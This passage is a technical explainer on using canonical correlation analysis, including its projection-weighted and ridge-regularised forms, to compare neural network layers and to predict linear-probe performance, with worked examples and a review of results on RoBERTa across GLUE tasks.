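# Canonical correlation analysis for comparing neural network layers and predicting probing performance

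## What canonical correlation measures between a layer and a set of labels

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method that describes how two sets of variables measured on the same objects relate to each other. It finds a weighted sum of the variables in each set such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search for further pairs. Harold Hotelling introduced the method in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936) for problems such as relating people's scores on several mental tests to their physical measurements.

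When machine-learning researchers apply canonical correlation analysis to neural networks, one set of variables is the activity of a layer, and the other is either a set of labels for the network's inputs or the activity of a second layer. The case with labels is simpler and similar to probing, which the field already uses widely.

### Layers, representations and probes

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, with one for each unit in the layer. This list is the layer's representation of the input. Stacking the lists for a dataset of n inputs gives a matrix with one row per input.

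To find out what information a representation contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations of one layer and predicts some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the object in a photograph. They keep the network frozen while training the probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used a probe that computes softmax(Ph + b), where h is the representation, P and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax converts the result into class probabilities. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the validation error of their probes fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 after the last block of layers, with one very small increase along the way.

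Other properties do not follow this trend. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the identity of the input token (a word or part of one) was hardest to recover with probes around the middle half of the network. It became easier to recover in later layers, then harder again near the end.

So it is hard to predict which layer suits a given property. The obvious remedy is to train a probe on every layer, but the work multiplies with the number of layers, properties, models and random seeds, and each probe has its own settings to tune. Probes can also take up a lot of memory. The first layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, have a few million features each, and Alain and Bengio estimate that the parameters of a single probe there would take a few gigabytes or more. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that larger probes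 also need more training data, which slows the diagnosis.

In *Hidden State Variability of Pretrained Language Models Can Guide Computation Reduction*, Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2022) hoped to save computation when adapting a language model to a new task by adapting only some of its layers. Training on every layer first would have offset some of that saving. A score that needs no such training would serve just as well, provided that it ranks the layers in the same order as the probes do.

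CCA is a natural way to measure how a layer relates to a set of labels. Alain and Bengio noted that Raghu and colleagues had computed it between intermediate layers and the true labels in 2017, and took the result as an indication of how easily one could predict the label from each layer.

### The optimisation and its solution

Write X for the matrix of representations, with n rows (inputs) and p columns (units), and Y for the second set of variables on the same n inputs. Subtract from every column its mean. CCA picks a weight vector a for the columns of X and a weight vector b for the columns of Y, so that Xa and Yb are each a list of n numbers. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation that any choice of weights can reach:

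ρ₁ = max over a and b of aᵀMb / √(aᵀTa · bᵀLb)

Here T = XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix of the layer, L = YᵀY/n is the covariance matrix of the other set, and M = XᵀY/n holds the covariances between the two. The second canonical correlation, ρ₂, is the highest correlation that a new pair of weight vectors can reach if the new Xa must be uncorrelated with the old Xa, and the new Yb with the old Yb. Further correlations are found in the same way until the smaller set has no linearly independent directions left.

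That sounds like a job for step-by-step training, but a change of variables solves it in one go. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out the argument for neural networks. Put u = T¹ᐟ²a and v = L¹ᐟ²b. The denominator shrinks to the lengths of u and v, and the whole fraction becomes uᵀKv / (‖u‖‖v‖), with

K = T⁻¹ᐟ² M L⁻¹ᐟ²

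K is the whitened cross-covariance matrix. Whitening a layer stretches and rotates its activations until every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. The singular value decomposition factorises K as UΛVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1. The diagonal of Λ contains the canonical correlations, which are non-negative and ordered from largest to smallest. Each column u of U gives a set of weights on the units through a = T⁻¹ᐟ²u. The inverse square roots exist only when no unit is an exact linear combination of the others. Real layers often come close to violating this condition, so practitioners add a small ridge term to the covariance matrices and compute the score on held-out inputs.

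Applying an invertible linear map to either side does not change the canonical correlations. If we replace X by XA, where A is any invertible matrix, we can still form every weighted sum Xa, now with the weights A⁻¹a. The set of available sums is the same, so the best correlation is too. Hotelling started from this property. If one records a person's full height and shoulder height instead of shoulder height and the distance from shoulder to crown, the relation of body build to anything else should stay the same. He also showed that every measure unchanged by invertible linear maps is a function of the canonical correlations.

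Multiplying one unit's output in a layer by a thousand, or mixing all the units by a rotation, therefore has no effect on ρ. A linear probe without a penalty on its weights is also unaffected, because it can undo such changes in its own weight matrix. This invariance is an advantage when ρ stands in for such a probe. It is more contentious when the goal is to compare two networks, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argued against it.

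### From several correlations to one score

CCA returns a list ρ₁, …, ρᵣ, and ranking layers takes a single number. Two summaries are plain averages:

mean CCA = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ

mean squared CCA = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ²

Squaring favours a layer with a few strong correlations over one with many middling ones. Morcos and colleagues proposed a third summary, projection-weighted CCA or PWCCA, because they doubted that all the directions CCA finds matter equally to the layer:

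PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum Xaᵢ, rescaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column of activations of unit j. The weight αᵢ is large when hᵢ resembles the activations of many units, and small when hᵢ reflects only a faint pattern in them.

Suppose a layer and a three-class labelling have canonical correlations of 0.9 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the mean square is 0.45. If the direction with the 0.9 correlation is faint and gets only a tenth of the total weight, PWCCA is 0.36. An unpenalised linear probe would make full use of that faint direction, so the down-weighting seems to make PWCCA worse at predicting what such a probe finds. A probe with a strong penalty on its weights would have more trouble using faint directions, so PWCCA might predict its results better.

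The weighting also means that PWCCA is not invariant to linear maps. Rescaling a unit leaves the individual correlations unchanged but changes the αᵢ, because they depend on the raw activations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that the score is also asymmetric, since its weights come from only one of the two inputs and swapping the inputs gives a different number.

### How labels enter

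CCA works on numeric vectors, so class labels are usually coded as one-hot vectors, with a one at the position of the input's class and zeros elsewhere. With C classes, Y has C columns, and multiplying Y by a weight vector b assigns each class a number. CCA between a layer and labels therefore finds the class scores and the weighted sum of units that correlate most strongly. For labels such as "negative", "neutral" and "positive", the best scoring might put "neutral" halfway between the others or close to one of them, depending on the layer.

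Stuetzle (1993), in *Connections between Canonical Correlation Analysis, Linear Discriminant Analysis, and Optimal Scaling*, worked out what the correlation amounts to in this case. Hold the unit weights a fixed and ask which scoring fits Xa best. Least squares gives each class the average of Xa over its members. The squared correlation between Xa and that scoring is then the share of the variance of Xa that lies between the class averages:

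ρ² = aᵀBa / aᵀTa

B is the between-class covariance, Σₖ (nₖ/n) μₖμₖᵀ, where nₖ is the number of inputs in class k and μₖ is their mean representation after centring. The total covariance T is B + W, where W is the pooled within-class covariance. The weights a that maximise the ratio satisfy Ba = ρ²Ta, and the other solutions give the remaining correlations. The squared canonical correlations are therefore the eigenvalues of T⁻¹B.

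Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical classification method, chooses directions that maximise a slightly different ratio, aᵀBa / aᵀWa. Since ρ² equals aᵀBa / (aᵀBa + aᵀWa), which rises exactly when the LDA ratio rises, LDA and canonical correlation analysis find the same directions.

C classes can give at most C − 1 non-zero correlations, and fewer if the layer has fewer than C − 1 units. After centring, the class means, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so the last mean follows from the others and B has rank at most C − 1. The labels are also redundant, because the entries of a one-hot vector always add up to one. Stanford's lecture notes *Penalized discriminants* point out that the label covariance L is singular, so the calculation has to leave out the redundant direction. Averaging over C correlations instead of C − 1 understates the score, and with two classes halves it.

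With two classes, Y reduces to one column of zeros and ones, so there is only one correlation, ρ. Mean CCA and PWCCA both equal ρ, and mean squared CCA equals ρ². Any two distinct numbers for the classes would give the same correlation up to its sign. CCA finds the weighted sum of units that correlates best with this 0/1 variable, as does ordinary least-squares regression. ρ² is the R² of that regression, the share of the variance in the labels that the layer explains linearly.

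Nie, Chen and colleagues, in *On the Equivalence of Linear Discriminant Analysis and Least Squares Regression*, call the equivalence well known for two classes but more challenging for more than two, since it then depends on a special coding of the classes. CCA supplies such a coding itself. Regressing its i-th scoring of the classes on the layer gives an R² of ρᵢ², so mean squared CCA is the average R² over C − 1 uncorrelated scorings.

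Layer-to-label CCA and a linear probe thus search among the same weighted sums of units, but with different objectives. The usual linear probe is trained to maximise the probability it gives to the correct class, then scored by its accuracy. CCA minimises squared error and reports a correlation, so spread within a class lowers the score even where it causes no mistakes. For example, suppose two equally common classes are spread evenly along some direction, one from −1.9 to −0.1 and the other from 0.1 to 1.9, and nothing else in the layer distinguishes them. A threshold at zero classifies every input correctly, but ρ is 0.89.

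### Two layers with the same class means

A small calculation makes the behaviour of the score concrete. Imagine a layer with two units and a task with two equally common classes, whose mean representations differ by d = (1, 0.4). The between-class covariance is then B = ddᵀ/4. Let

q = dᵀW⁻¹d

be the squared distance between the class means, measured in units of the spread within classes. The best weights are a = W⁻¹d. With them aᵀBa is q²/4 and aᵀWa is q, so

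ρ² = (q/4) / (1 + q/4)

If both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance W, LDA assigns an input to the class whose mean is nearer in these units (Stanford's *Discriminant analysis* notes). The means are √q apart and the boundary is halfway between them, so the accuracy is Φ(√q/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Now compare two layers that have this same d and differ only in the noise of the second unit.

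| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class variances of the two units | 4 and 4 | 4 and 0.04 |
| q | 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 | 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 |
| ρ² | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| ρ | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy of Gaussian discriminant | 61% | 85% |

A plot of the class means would show no difference between A and B. In layer B, the second unit accounts for less than 2% of the layer's total variance, and the classes differ on it by only 0.4. But its standard deviation within a class is 0.2, so the gap is two standard deviations wide, and nearly all of the separation comes from this unit. CCA detects this separation because whitening rescales all directions to have the same variance. Multiplying the unit's output by ten would increase both the gap and the within-class variance to 4, and q would still be 4.25.

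Eliminating q from the two formulas gives accuracy = Φ(ρ/√(1 − ρ²)), which always rises with ρ. So for balanced Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, ranking layers by canonical correlation gives the same order as ranking them by the best accuracy any classifier can reach. This is the most favourable case for CCA. Classes in actual layers are skewed and lumpy, with unequal spreads, so experiments are needed to find out how closely the two rankings agree there.

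The relation between ρ and accuracy holds across layers on one task but can fail between tasks. If one class made up 90% of the inputs in layer B, the product of the class shares in the formula would drop from 1/4 to 0.09, and ρ would fall from 0.72 to 0.53. The best classifier's accuracy would rise from 85% to 93%, because always guessing the common class is already 90% accurate. A higher ρ on one task than on another may only mean that the first task's classes are more balanced.

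### What a linear score misses

If two classes form concentric rings, both have their mean at the centre, so B and ρ are zero even though distance from the centre identifies the class of every point. Xie and colleagues mention this shape as a limitation of their own measure, which also relies on class means, but judge it rare inside deep networks. Raw pixels are a less extreme example. They contain all the information ResNet-50 gets about a photograph, because later layers can only keep or lose information, yet a linear probe on them is wrong 99% of the time. A low canonical correlation at some layer therefore means that the property is hard to read there with a weighted sum, though it may be present in another form. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which uses linear probes to study what language models encode about the letters in a word, gives the same warning about its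 results.

A more flexible probe would detect the rings, but it may learn to solve the task itself, so its score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the layer encodes. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records a common view that linear probes reveal features the network itself uses, whereas complex ones may infer features that it does not. The claim about linear probes has not held up well. On word-level tasks, even a linear probe can score highly by memorising which word has which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task that gives each word a random label. If a probe does nearly as well on the control task, its score on the real task is little evidence about the representation. CCA also fits its weights to labels and has no built-in protection against this problem.

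A layer can also score highly on a property that the network never learned. In Alain and Bengio's experiments, the layers of a small digit-recognition network with random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2% before any training.

A probe can read information that the trained network does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing, which remains in the activations although no later step uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with synthetic data in which one property was pure noise with respect to the main task. Probes still recovered that property well above chance. Models evidently learn some properties incidentally, and the same experiments suggested that smaller representations do so less.

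Recent language models also show a gap between what can be decoded from a representation and what the model relies on. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined how four models encode the broader category a concept belongs to. Linear maps recovered this relation with accuracies between roughly 0.5 and 0.9. In one of the models, Qwen3 14B, accuracy was often reasonable, but the directions the method found had only weak control over which words the model predicted. Showing that a model relies on a property requires an intervention. Elazar and colleagues, for example, used a probe to locate the directions that carry a property, removed them from the representation, and measured how much the model's performance changed. The same test could be run on the directions that CCA finds, but the correlation alone does not show that the model relies on them.

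## Regularisation, cross-validation and computing cost

The worked examples above used known class means and variances. In practice, researchers estimate the covariance matrices from a sample of inputs, and CCA picks the weights that give the highest correlation on that sample. A wide layer has so many possible weighted sums that some match the labels by chance. Inverting the covariance matrix also magnifies small numerical errors when some directions in the layer have almost no variance.

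### How much correlation noise produces

Suppose a coin flip decides the label of each of n inputs, so that no layer has any relation to the labels. After centring, the labels form a vector of n numbers that add up to zero, which leaves n − 1 dimensions for it to point in. The weighted sums Xa of a layer with D independent units fill D of those dimensions. R² is the share of the label vector's squared length that falls inside them. A random vector spreads its squared length evenly on average, so

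expected R² = D / (n − 1)

The language model RoBERTa-large has 1,024 units in each of its 24 layers. With 2,000 inputs, the expected R² is 1,024/1,999, or 0.51, and ρ is about 0.72. Layer B in the earlier example reached the same value with a real difference between its classes.

With more than two classes, the formula gives the expected mean squared CCA, and the largest correlation is higher. Once D reaches n − 1, the layer fits any labelling perfectly. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that if two representations each have n independent directions, any similarity score that is invariant to invertible linear maps gives both the same similarity to any third representation.

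Real signal does not remove the inflation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, again with 1,024 units and 2,000 inputs. If the data are roughly Gaussian, the in-sample R² is about

1 − (1 − R²_true)(n − 1 − D)/(n − 1) = 1 − 0.75 × 975/1,999 = 0.63

which makes ρ about 0.80. On new inputs, the same fitted weights would reach a correlation of only about 0.25, because most of what they learned was noise. The true value lies between the two.

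Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, found this pattern in simulations where they knew the true correlation. In-sample estimates were too high, and cross-validated estimates were too low by a similar amount. The errors depended mainly on the number of samples per feature, counting the features of both sets together. Studies relating brain scans to behaviour typically have about five samples per feature, and the example with 2,000 inputs has about two.

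*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, a replication study in psychiatry, reran an analysis that related brain connectivity to clinical symptoms, with about 1.3 subjects per variable. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.98, but fell to roughly zero on held-out subjects. Part of the inflation came from an earlier step that selected 150 of about 30,000 connectivity features because they correlated with the same subjects' symptoms. Preselecting units by their relation to the labels causes the same problem, unless the selection uses only the inputs reserved for fitting.

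In-sample scoring distorts the ranking of layers within one transformer less than it distorts the scores themselves. All the layers usually have the same D, and researchers score them on the same n inputs. The expected in-sample R² then rises with the true R², so the layers stay in order on average. The differences between them shrink, by about half in this example, so sampling noise can reverse them more easily. In a network whose layers differ in width, even the order is unreliable. With 2,000 inputs and random labels, a layer of 256 units would have an expected in-sample R² of 0.13, compared with 0.51 for a layer of 1,024.

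### Why the inverse is unstable

The numerical problem has a different cause and can occur with any amount of data. The layer's covariance matrix factors as T = VΛVᵀ. The columns of V are the layer's principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, and Λ holds the variance λ along each. Whitening applies the matrix T⁻¹ᐟ², which multiplies each direction by 1/√λ. If two units are almost copies of each other, their difference has a tiny variance, say 10⁻⁸, and whitening multiplies that difference by 10,000.

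Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. If the largest variance in the layer is 100, rounding errors in T are around 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the variance of the faint direction. The computed λ is then mostly rounding error. It may come out negative, and then it has no real square root and the calculation fails.

A layer whose directions all have variance 1 would not have this numerical problem, but CCA would overfit just as badly with too few inputs. Both problems occur when there are fewer inputs than units, because the sample covariance matrix is then singular. The covariance matrix of one-hot labels is singular however many inputs there are.

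### Ridge terms

The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix before inverting it. The matrix K from the previous section becomes

K = (T + ε₁I)⁻¹ᐟ² M (L + ε₂I)⁻¹ᐟ²

where I is the identity matrix, ε₁ is the ridge term for the layer and ε₂ the one for the labels or other variables. Vinod proposed this "canonical ridge" in 1976 for samples that were too small. As *Sparse Canonical Correlation Analysis via Concave Minimization* (2019) notes, it makes the matrices easier to invert at the cost of two more settings to choose. Xie and colleagues, who used it on language models, cite a later treatment by De Bie and De Moor, *On the regularization of canonical correlation analysis* (2003).

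Adding ε₁I leaves the principal components alone and raises each variance from λ to λ + ε₁. Ridge whitening therefore divides a direction by √(λ + ε₁) instead of √λ, and its variance becomes, instead of 1,

λ / (λ + ε₁)

With ε₁ = 0.001, a direction of variance 1 keeps 99.9% of its whitened variance, a direction of variance 0.001 keeps 50%, and a direction of variance 10⁻⁸ keeps 0.001%. Whitening multiplies no direction by more than 1/√ε₁, about 32.

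The same factor determines how much each direction can add to the score. Kornblith and colleagues derived the sum of the squared singular values of K, which in the notation used here is

Σ σ² = Σᵢⱼ [λᵢ/(λᵢ + ε₁)] [μⱼ/(μⱼ + ε₂)] cᵢⱼ²

Here μⱼ is the variance of the j-th principal component of the second set, and cᵢⱼ is its correlation with the i-th component of the layer. Without ridge terms, both brackets equal 1, so even the lowest-variance component gets full weight.

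The formula also shows how much regularisation reduces overfitting. For random two-class labels and a negligible ε₂, the expected σ² falls from D/(n − 1) to d/(n − 1), where d is the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + ε₁) over all components. For example, if a layer has 100 directions of variance 1 and 924 of variance 0.001, setting ε₁ = 0.01 gives a d of about 183 instead of 1,024, and the expected σ² falls from 0.51 to 0.09.

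These singular values are no longer correlations, as Kornblith and colleagues point out, and they shrink towards zero as the ridge terms grow. *Canonical correlation analysis in high dimensions with structured regularization* (Tuzhilina, Tozzi and Hastie, 2020) therefore uses the ridge terms only to find the weights. It evaluates the result with the ordinary correlation between the two weighted sums on held-out data.

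### Choosing the size of the ridge term

If ε₁ is too small, low-variance directions still get nearly full weight and CCA fits noise. If ε₁ is far larger than every variance in the layer, T + ε₁I is almost a multiple of the identity, so the layer is hardly whitened. When both ridge terms are that large, the method maximises covariance instead of correlation, and it favours high-variance directions even if they correlate only weakly with the labels. *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) makes this transition explicit by writing the regularised matrix as (1 − c)T + cI. Setting c = 0 on both sides gives plain CCA, and c = 1 gives partial least squares, which maximises covariance. For layer-to-layer comparisons, the ridge terms also move CCA towards linear CKA.

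Layers A and B from the previous section show the effect of too much regularisation. They differ only in that B's second unit has much less noise. The table gives the true correlation obtained with the ridge weights, calculated from the known means and variances, so overfitting does not affect it.

| ε₁ | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
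| 1 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Very large | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Layer B's useful unit has a variance of only 0.08, so a ridge term of 1 removes nearly all of its contribution. The two layers look nearly alike at the bottom of the table. Layer A's result does not change, because its units have equal noise and the best weights already point along the difference between the class means.

No single value of ε₁ suits every layer, because ridge CCA, unlike plain CCA, is not invariant to rescaling. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten multiplies its variances by a hundred, so the same ridge term has a hundredth of the effect. A fixed ε₁ would therefore regularise layers with small activations more strongly than layers with large ones. Researchers can either choose ε₁ separately for each layer or first rescale the layers to a common total variance.

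The ridge term for the labels often matters much less. When C classes are equally common, all C − 1 usable directions of the one-hot labels have the same variance, 1/C. Adding ε₂ shrinks them all by the same factor, so the fitted directions and their ordinary correlations on held-out data don't change. The same holds for two classes, however unbalanced, because there is only one usable direction. In these cases ε₂ only prevents a division by zero, so there is no need to search over several values of it. It matters when there are more than two classes and they are unbalanced, or when the second set is continuous, such as a sound spectrum or another layer.

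Kornblith and colleagues had reservations about ridge terms because they thought choosing them by cross-validation took a lot of computation and gave an estimate that depended on the sample size. They also thought regularisation made the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. They were comparing two networks, which doesn't require the fitted weights to work on new data. Their objections are weaker when CCA stands in for a probe, because a probe's held-out accuracy also depends on the number of training examples and how strongly its weights were penalised.

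### Dropping directions instead

SVCCA, a variant of CCA for neural networks, removes low-variance directions before running CCA. It keeps just enough of the top principal components of each set to reach a chosen share of the total variance, usually 99%. Each direction therefore gets a factor of either 1 or 0, whereas the ridge factor falls gradually as variance decreases.

The variance cut-off can greatly affect the correlation. In layer B, the top component accounts for 98.2% of the variance, so a 99% threshold keeps both components and gives a correlation of 0.72, while a 98% threshold drops the second and gives 0.24. Truncation also does not prevent overfitting within the components it keeps. With 500 components and 2,000 inputs, random labels still produce an expected R² of 0.25.

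Truncation does not always replace the ridge terms. In *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, Pasad (2025) lists four settings for SVCCA (two ridge terms and two variance thresholds) and two for plain CCA. She preferred projection-weighted CCA for her main analysis partly because it needs no additional settings.

A third approach assumes that only a few of the original variables matter and sets the weights of the rest to exactly zero. Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, developed a fast method of this kind and used it to relate a language model's embeddings of newsgroup posts to the words in the posts. The resulting directions were easy to interpret. For example, one separated posts about computer hardware from posts about operating systems and graphics. But when several variables correlate strongly, such methods tend to keep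 one and discard the others. This suits a list of words better than a neural layer, where a property may be spread over hundreds of correlated units and still be detectable with a linear probe.

### The held-out procedure

Xie and colleagues used nearly the same procedure as Pasad, Shi and Livescu did in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2022) to choose the ridge terms and score a layer on data not used in the fit. The procedure for one layer and one property is as follows.

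1. Draw a sample of inputs, run them through the frozen network, and record the layer's representation and the label of each.
2. Divide the sample into ten parts. Eight are for fitting, one is for choosing the ridge terms and one is for the final score.
3. Compute T, L and M on the eight fitting parts, and find the projections for every candidate pair (ε₁, ε₂).
4. Apply each set of projections to the ninth part, compute the ordinary correlations there, and keep the pair with the best result.
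5. Apply the projections from that pair to the tenth part. The mean or weighted mean of the correlations there is the score.
6. Repeat with different splits and fresh samples, and average the scores.

The tenth part is necessary because the winning pair in step 4 scored highest partly by luck. Tuzhilina and colleagues measured this effect in a study of 153 people that related activity in 229 brain regions to nine questionnaire scores. The best of nine ridge terms, from 0.001 to 100,000, gave a cross-validated correlation of 0.148. When they repeated the whole search and scored each winner on people not used to choose it, the average correlation was 0.044, with wide error bands. The gap should be much smaller with thousands of inputs, but keeping an extra part for scoring takes little extra work.

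For each language task, Xie and colleagues drew two samples with equal numbers from every class and ran the procedure three times on each, so each layer's score is based on six runs. They tried several sample sizes but did not list them. They call the procedure 10-fold cross-validation, although in the full version of that method each of the ten parts is used once as the test set. Their score is the average of all the correlations except the last, which was always close to zero and which they attributed to noise. The redundancy of one-hot labels would also make the last correlation close to zero.

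Pasad and colleagues drew three samples and split each in three ways, which gives nine scores per layer. They used projection-weighted CCA. Their recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks:

| Property | Sample size | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sound spectrum | about 180,000 frames from 500 utterances | 80 continuous values per frame |
| Phone (speech sound) | about 7,000 segments | 39 phones |
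| Word | about 7,000 segments | 500 words |

In an earlier study (2021), Pasad and two colleagues had fitted and scored CCA on the same data. They report that the trends across layers stayed similar after they switched to held-out scoring as the safer method. The D/(n − 1) formula suggests why. In the larger models, which have 1,024 units per layer, noise alone would give an expected mean squared CCA of less than 0.01 with 180,000 frames. With 7,000 segments the figure is 0.15, which is enough to distort the scores but is about the same for every layer. Their finding is therefore better evidence for the 2021 trends across layers than for the size of the 2021 scores. It would not apply to a sample of 2,000 inputs, or to a network whose layers differ in width.

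Even a held-out score is noisy when the test set is small. If a sample of 2,000 leaves 200 inputs for scoring, a single correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.07. Averaging six independent runs would reduce it to about 0.03, though runs that share a sample are not fully independent. Differences between layers are somewhat more reliable, because all layers are scored on the same inputs and share much of the error.

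The held-out data must also be truly separate from the data used for fitting, because neighbouring frames of speech overlap in content, as do sentences from the same document. If near-copies appear in both sets, the score partly measures memorisation, even in a large sample. Splitting by utterance or document avoids this. A useful check is to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole procedure, which should give a score close to zero.

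### What the calculation costs

For a layer with D units and n inputs, computing the covariance matrix takes about nD² multiplications, and decomposing it takes roughly 10D³.

A full analysis with 24 layers, six runs per layer and an illustrative grid of five values for each ridge term requires 24 × 6 × 25 = 3,600 fits. Adding ε₁ to the diagonal changes only the variances in Λ, not V, so one decomposition is enough for all 25 pairs of ridge values, and the layer covariance is decomposed only 24 × 6 = 144 times. Each further pair needs just a rescaling and the decomposition of a matrix with D rows and one column per class, which is quick for a handful of classes. The saving is smaller for layer-to-layer CCA, where K is as large as the covariance matrices and must be decomposed again for every pair.

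The next table gives rough figures for this, using two samples of 2,000 sentences, 1,600 of which are used in each fit. The figures assume 1,024 units per layer, three classes, 40 tokens per sentence and a network with 300 million weights.

| Step | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Running 4,000 sentences through the network | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 144 covariance matrices | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 144 decompositions | 1.5 × 10¹² |
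| 3,600 decompositions, if none are reused | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Linear probes: 144 fits, five learning rates, 20 passes over the data | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |

Running the network takes the most compute, and both CCA and probes require it. One pass yields the representations of all 24 layers, so total compute depends mainly on how many inputs the method needs. CCA with reused decompositions then adds only a few percent.

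By this count, small linear probes need even less arithmetic than CCA. A probe with C classes needs about 2nDC multiplications per pass over the data, far fewer than nD² when C is three. Probes compare less well on running time. With batches of eight inputs, the 720 training runs in the table would take nearly three million small steps, one after another, while CCA consists of a few hundred large matrix operations that modern processors handle efficiently. A gradient-trained probe also needs a learning rate and a stopping rule. Xie and colleagues avoided most of this tuning by fixing one learning rate per task for all layers.

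Larger probes take more computation than CCA. Xie and colleagues used the standard RoBERTa classification head, which has a hidden layer and about a million weights. Each training pass over the data takes about as much computation as two covariance matrices, and they trained for 20 passes. If such a probe uses the full MNLI training set of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs, running the network on all of them takes about a hundred times as much computation as running it on 4,000. Pasad and colleagues compared CCA with a still more demanding method, which was to train a speech recogniser or another task model on each layer, or on every other layer in the large models to save computation. Their claim that CCA takes much less computation, because it needs fewer samples and has a closed-form solution, is convincing for that comparison.

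Very wide layers need a different calculation because a layer with two million features would have a covariance matrix of four trillion entries, about 16 terabytes in single precision. When D is far larger than n, Tuzhilina and colleagues replace the n × D matrix of representations with an n × n matrix that gives exactly the same ridge CCA solution. Their program handled 90,368 features from 153 people in 20 seconds. For convolutional layers, a Fourier transform can also split the problem into smaller ones.

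A ridge classifier is the closest competitor to CCA in the amount of computation it needs. It predicts the one-hot labels by penalised least squares, with weights (T + ε₁I)⁻¹M, and assigns each input to the class with the highest output. Like CCA, it has a closed-form solution, and it can reuse the same 144 decompositions, so it needs about as much computation. The columns of its weight matrix span the same (C − 1)-dimensional subspace as CCA's projections, so the two methods extract the same information from the layer. With two classes, the two methods' weights are identical up to scale.

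A researcher who has computed ridge CCA for a set of class labels can therefore obtain the held-out accuracy of a linear probe with almost no extra computation. Saving computation is a good reason to prefer CCA to a large probe trained by gradient descent on the full dataset, but not a reason to prefer it to a ridge classifier.

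## RoBERTa on six language tasks: CCA against a simpler measure

Many researchers use larger probes than a ridge classifier and train them by gradient descent. In 2022 Xie and colleagues tested whether CCA ranks layers in the same order as such probes do, using RoBERTa-large, a language model that Facebook's researchers trained to fill in missing words. They were mainly interested in their own score, the variability ratio ν, which is simpler than CCA. They compared ν with CCA and other alternatives, and CCA predicted probing performance better than ν on all six tasks.

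### Six tasks and 24 layers

The tasks come from GLUE, a collection of English language understanding tests. For every input and every layer, Xie and colleagues averaged the representations of all the tokens except CLS, a special token at the start of the input. They trained one classification head per layer on these averages and scored each head on GLUE's development set. They then correlated the 24 probing scores with the 24 values of each measure.

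| Task | What the classifier decides | Probing score | CCA | ν | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | Matthews correlation | 0.977 | −0.901 | −0.914 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it or neither? | Accuracy | 0.977 | −0.885 | −0.493 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | F1 | 0.934 | −0.874 | −0.593 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | Accuracy | 0.988 | −0.915 | −0.514 |
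| QQP | Are two questions duplicates? | F1 | 0.989 | −0.984 | −0.723 |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | Accuracy | 0.986 | −0.913 | −0.798 |

The correlations for ν and effective rank are negative because low values of these measures indicate a good layer. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation between layers that each measure accounts for, which is 87% to 98% for CCA and 76% to 97% for ν.

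On the five tasks with two classes, the CCA score is a single held-out correlation, so CCA amounts to a regularised linear regression. The probe has a hidden layer and could have used non-linear patterns that CCA cannot detect. The CCA and probe curves almost overlap when plotted on separate axes, but they would have separated if those patterns had been much stronger in some layers than in others.

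CCA and ν both had their lowest correlation on MRPC and their highest on QQP. Noise in the probing scores may explain part of this. The MRPC development set has only 408 sentence pairs, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about two percentage points. The QQP development set has about 40,000 pairs.

### What ν leaves out

The idea for ν came from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in image classifiers in 2020. As training converges, the top-layer representations of images from the same class contract into a tight cluster. Xie and colleagues reasoned that a layer of a language model might already be well suited to a task if its classes formed tight, well-separated clusters before any training on that task. They defined

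ν = (1/C) trace(Σ_w Σ_b†)

where C is the number of classes. Σ_w is the covariance within each class, averaged over the classes, and Σ_b is the covariance of the class means. Unlike W and B in the formulas for CCA, both give every class equal weight, whatever its size. The symbol † stands for the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it is not zero. Here those are the directions in which the class means differ.

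With two classes there is one such direction, the line through the two means, and the formula reduces to

ν = 2s² / m²

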